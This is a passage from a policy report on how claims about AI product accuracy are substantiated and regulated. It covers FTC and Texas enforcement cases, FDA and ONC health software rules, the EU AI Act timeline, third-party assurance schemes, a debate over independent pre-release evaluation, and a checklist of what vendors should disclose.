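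Workado said it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic text. Such a detector might do well on student essays and still be useless to an editor checking blog posts, so a test on essays would not represent the editor's work.

The final order allows Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims aren't misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them, which it must keep. These terms don't require outside testing or mention representative data, but a company could hardly support a claim about general text with results from academic text alone. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Crowell, says the standard for such evidence is still developing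 and will probably require information about how the model was trained and tested.

The order covers only claims, so a company that publishes no accuracy figures has nothing to substantiate. If regulators punish companies for unsupported figures but never require them to publish supported ones, they may encourage the silence that Brundage found among vendors of veterinary tools.

Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' charts and drafts clinical notes, in September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same threshold. The state's attorney general alleged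 that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

To support such a rate under the rule of three, a vendor would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than a year's work for 12 people. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to sample. A model could check the sample much faster, but the measured rate would then depend on how many severe errors the model missed.

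The state never had to prove its allegation in court. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, according to Healthcare Dive. The company paid nothing but accepted stricter terms for future marketing (Manatt, *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*), including disclosure requirements (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). The case shows that a state can challenge an accuracy figure under ordinary consumer law, but it doesn't establish whether this figure was wrong.

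### US rules for medical devices and health software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before companies can sell them. Its staff generally examine the maker's tests instead of running their own, so only the review of the evidence is independent.

A maker can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make and the tests each must pass, and the maker can then carry them out without a new application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which, like all FDA guidance, makes recommendations. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, a law firm's summary of the December 2024 version, reports that test data should typically represent the intended users and settings, be independent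 of the training data, and generally come from other sites.

The FDA has also drafted broader guidance on AI devices. According to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by another law firm, Fenwick, the FDA would expect makers to show that a device performs reliably in its intended use and to watch for changes in performance after release. The FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of lower priorities.

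Even after FDA review, a hospital may not know how an AI device will perform there. George Siontis, a cardiologist at the University of Bern, and colleagues examined the public evidence for all 903 AI devices then on the FDA's list. According to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, they concluded that problems over time and in wider use are hard to predict, and they warned that a device validated in one country may not work equally well on patients in another.

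Different rules apply to software that is not a medical device. Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including tools that another company built. These "source attributes" cover the tool's intended use, training data, funding, validation and known limits. Vendors must disclose how they validated a tool, but don't have to use representative data or an independent evaluator. The rule addresses the problem that outside researchers had with Epic's sepsis model, which was that only customers could read the documents on its accuracy.

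The requirement applies until 28 December 2026, when a new rule takes effect, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published the rule in October 2026. It removes both the 31 attributes and a related duty to manage the tools' risks.

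ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule already deal with safety. It expects to save $1.55 billion from the whole rule, which also removes many requirements unrelated to AI. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, welcomed several of the changes in a statement that doesn't mention AI.

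Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that most people who commented on the AI disclosures opposed removing them. Some of them said the real readers were hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams. This answers ONC's first argument well, because a committee deciding whether to buy a tool has time to read about training data even if a busy doctor doesn't. A hospital can still demand the same facts in its contract. A large hospital system will probably get them, but a small clinic may have too little bargaining power.

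### The EU's split between self-assessment and outside assessment

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Their test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, the developer assesses its own compliance. A developer of high-risk biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can assess its own compliance only if it follows recognised European standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, a government-designated outside assessor. AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, still needs it under the Act.

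The Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk but lets vendors in that category assess their own tools. The vendor of the triage tool would therefore need an outside assessor only if the tool were also a medical device that requires one, as many such tools probably are. The list also covers pricing for life and health insurance, but probably not an assistant that answers questions about home insurance.

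None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The EU postponed them through amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

| | Representative data | Independence | Position in early December 2026 |
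|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order on Workado | Not by name, but the evidence must support the claim | Not required | In force for Workado only |
| Texas settlement with Pieces | Not required | Not required | Binds Pieces only |
| FDA guidance on updates | Recommended | FDA staff review the maker's evidence | In use, not legally binding |
| US health software rule | Disclosure only | Not required | Ends on 28 December |
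| EU rules for high-risk AI | Required | Outside assessors for some biometric systems and regulated products | Not yet applicable |

### Assurance schemes

Assurance is a broader check than a single test, because the assessor looks both at how an organisation built a system and at how well it works. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a prototype from Carnegie Mellon University. An assessor interviews everyone from executives to users, collects data and documents, and grades each stage of the work on a four-level scale. One row of the scale covers evidence that a model will work in real conditions. It might apply to the insurance assistant like this:

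| Level | What the team has done | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | Has not considered how the model will perform in real use | A sales demonstration |
| Basic | Has tested it on held-out cases without connecting the results to real conditions | Questions that a language model wrote from the policies |
| Intermediate | Has tested it in conditions that reasonably approximate real variation | A random sample of 40 insurers' questions |
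| Industry-leading | Has tested it in conditions that closely approximate real variation | The same sample, with scanned policies and questions from a flood |

A parallel row grades how well the model actually generalises. The separation is useful because a team's care doesn't reliably show how good its model is. But assessors must largely use their own judgement to distinguish "reasonably" from "closely", and some of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed expected assessors to judge inconsistently.

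The system as a whole then gets one of four grades, and the lowest means the assessor had too little access to evaluate it. A vendor can't improve its grade by withholding its records, and the customer can still tell an unproven tool from one that failed.

The team tried the scheme on two systems, a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing allocation tool at a public agency. Staff at the company described "building something that no one was asking for", and the company had already abandoned the tool. An assessor who interviewed the intended users at the start might have saved the company the expense of building it. But the team collected no data or performance results from either system, so the trials didn't test the half of the scheme that grades outcomes. The funding came partly from a research centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that could profit from a market for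 assurance.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit for the leading AI developers, ranging from audits of limited length and access to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, so a developer with a low-level audit isn't necessarily less safe. The proposal concerns safety and security, so even a top-level audit wouldn't show that a model can answer questions about flood cover.

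### Whether the law should require independent evaluation before release

One side would require someone with no stake in the result to test a tool before customers can buy it. The other side thinks a developer's own tests are enough if the developer releases the tool in stages and pays for any harm it causes. Each side has the better argument on some of the five premises.

The argument for requiring independent evaluation starts from the vendor's freedom to choose flattering test cases. An independent evaluator could draw a random sample of customers' requests, including requests from unhappy customers. But outsiders rarely have access to the records. The researchers who tested legal assistants had to guess what lawyers ask, whereas OpenAI could replay more than a million real conversations. This is a better reason to give evaluators access than to do without them, since they could select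 and grade the cases on the vendor's computers without taking any records away. For an entirely new use, there are no records to sample. Staged release then has an advantage, because the first users' requests are the first representative data.

The second premise is that the score reflects what customers need. Vendors tend to report the measure they know best, as Flock did with its character count, and an evaluator with no product to sell is freer to choose another. Evaluators may also choose badly, especially if they don't know the customer's work. But if the law prescribed one test, every vendor would train its models to pass it. A law could avoid both problems by requiring evaluators to justify their measure for each use and to include someone who does the customer's job.

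Staged release can measure real outcomes, which are better evidence than any score from a stored test. But the developer has to look for those outcomes, because automatic checks like Uber's mainly catch technical failures.

The dispute over who should review models is largely about money and competence. If a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, a strict evaluator may lose business to a lenient one. A regulator could assign evaluators and charge the developer a fixed fee, or customers could pay jointly. Either arrangement would make an evaluator's next contract depend less on a favourable verdict, though joint payment requires customers to organise before they have bought anything.

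A fixed fee is also hard on small vendors. A $100,000 evaluation costs $1,000 per customer for a vendor with 100 hospitals, but $50,000 for a vendor with two. A requirement that applied to every tool could protect large companies from competition. Limiting the requirement to high-stakes uses would reduce the problem but not remove it, since some small vendors make high-stakes tools.

One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues couldn't "fathom any organization" volunteering for outside assurance, because internal teams know the system and the business better. They may know more, but organisations' reluctance to volunteer is a reason to doubt that voluntary schemes will reach the vendors that most need checking. Anthropic had inside knowledge and still relied on a survey whose faults METR found largely by reading it. The shortage of qualified evaluators is a stronger objection to requiring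 outside assurance immediately. Training and accreditation have barely begun, and Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will use evaluations for show. If a law took effect before there were enough competent evaluators, many of the resulting certificates would be worthless.

Supporters of staged release make their strongest case against the fourth premise, that the customer will run the same system the evaluator tested. An evaluator who tests a triage tool before release can't test it with every hospital's records, thresholds and staffing. Developers also update their models every few months, so the certificate may describe a version that nobody uses any more. Pre-approved update plans like the FDA's could reduce the number of repeat evaluations, but nothing done before release replaces local validation. However, a small customer's local test will probably miss a serious error that occurs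 once in 500 answers. An evaluator with thousands of cases can find it, if the error occurs in most customers' settings.

An evaluation requirement is harder to design for general-purpose models because their developers don't know the uses in advance. It would make more sense to require the evaluation from a vendor that sells a model as a triage tool than from the developer of a general-purpose model.

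Liability would solve the problem in the decision rule if vendors had to pay for all the harm they cause. They would then have a reason to run every worthwhile test, and no regulator would have to estimate the costs. But to collect damages, victims have to discover the harm, show what caused it, and sue a company that can afford to pay. A patient's relatives may know that treatment came too late without being able to prove that a triage score was responsible. If one victim in ten succeeds, the vendor pays for about a tenth of the harm and, in the earlier example, skips the test. Courts could award higher damages to make up for the missing cases, but they would have to know how many were missing.

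Staged release reduces the number of people harmed before someone notices a fault, but it can't help the first people harmed if the harm is permanent. A Medicare pilot called WISeR, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in six states, shows the strength and weakness of checking after launch. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, which raised the total to 84%. But in the first three months, the government had to send compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, and by then patients had already waited. A test before launch might have caught some of these problems, such as a portal for doctors that wasn't ready.

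Delay can also do permanent harm. If the triage tool is good, some patients will die because the hospital spent six weeks testing it, though nobody will know which ones. The case for a requirement is therefore strong only where errors are serious, hard to notice and irreversible, and where a test has a good chance of finding them. The triage tool meets these conditions. For the drafting assistant, the developer's own tests and a cautious rollout are enough, because a clerk can correct its mistakes before posting the letter.

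### What a vendor's evidence statement should disclose

Whatever the law requires, a customer can ask for the evidence before it signs a contract and again with each new version. A vendor could provide the following in a few pages, without revealing its test questions or any customer's records:

- **Use:** the tasks and users the claim covers, and those the vendor didn't test
- **System:** the model version, prompt, settings, document search, connected tools and human checks in the test
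- **Cases:** where they came from, how the vendor selected them, the dates they cover, the number of customers who supplied them, and whether the model could have seen them in training
- **Results:** the number of cases and the success rate for each kind of task, with margins of error that allow for similar cases from the same customer
- **Exclusions:** every case left out of the figures, including timeouts, refusals and missing data
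- **Grading:** the rules, who or what applied them, and how often experts agreed with the grader and with one another
- **Pass mark:** the required score, who set it, when they set it, and why it is high enough for this use
- **Comparison:** results on the same cases for the previous version, a simple alternative and, where possible, people doing the job
- **Serious errors:** how many there were, what harm they could have done, and the highest rate consistent with the test
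- **Review:** who the reviewers were, what they saw, how long they had, who paid them, what changed because of their findings, and whether the vendor could block publication
- **Track record:** how earlier forecasts compared with results in use, and how many recent releases had no outside review
- **Expiry:** which changes would make the evidence out of date, and how the vendor will tell customers about them
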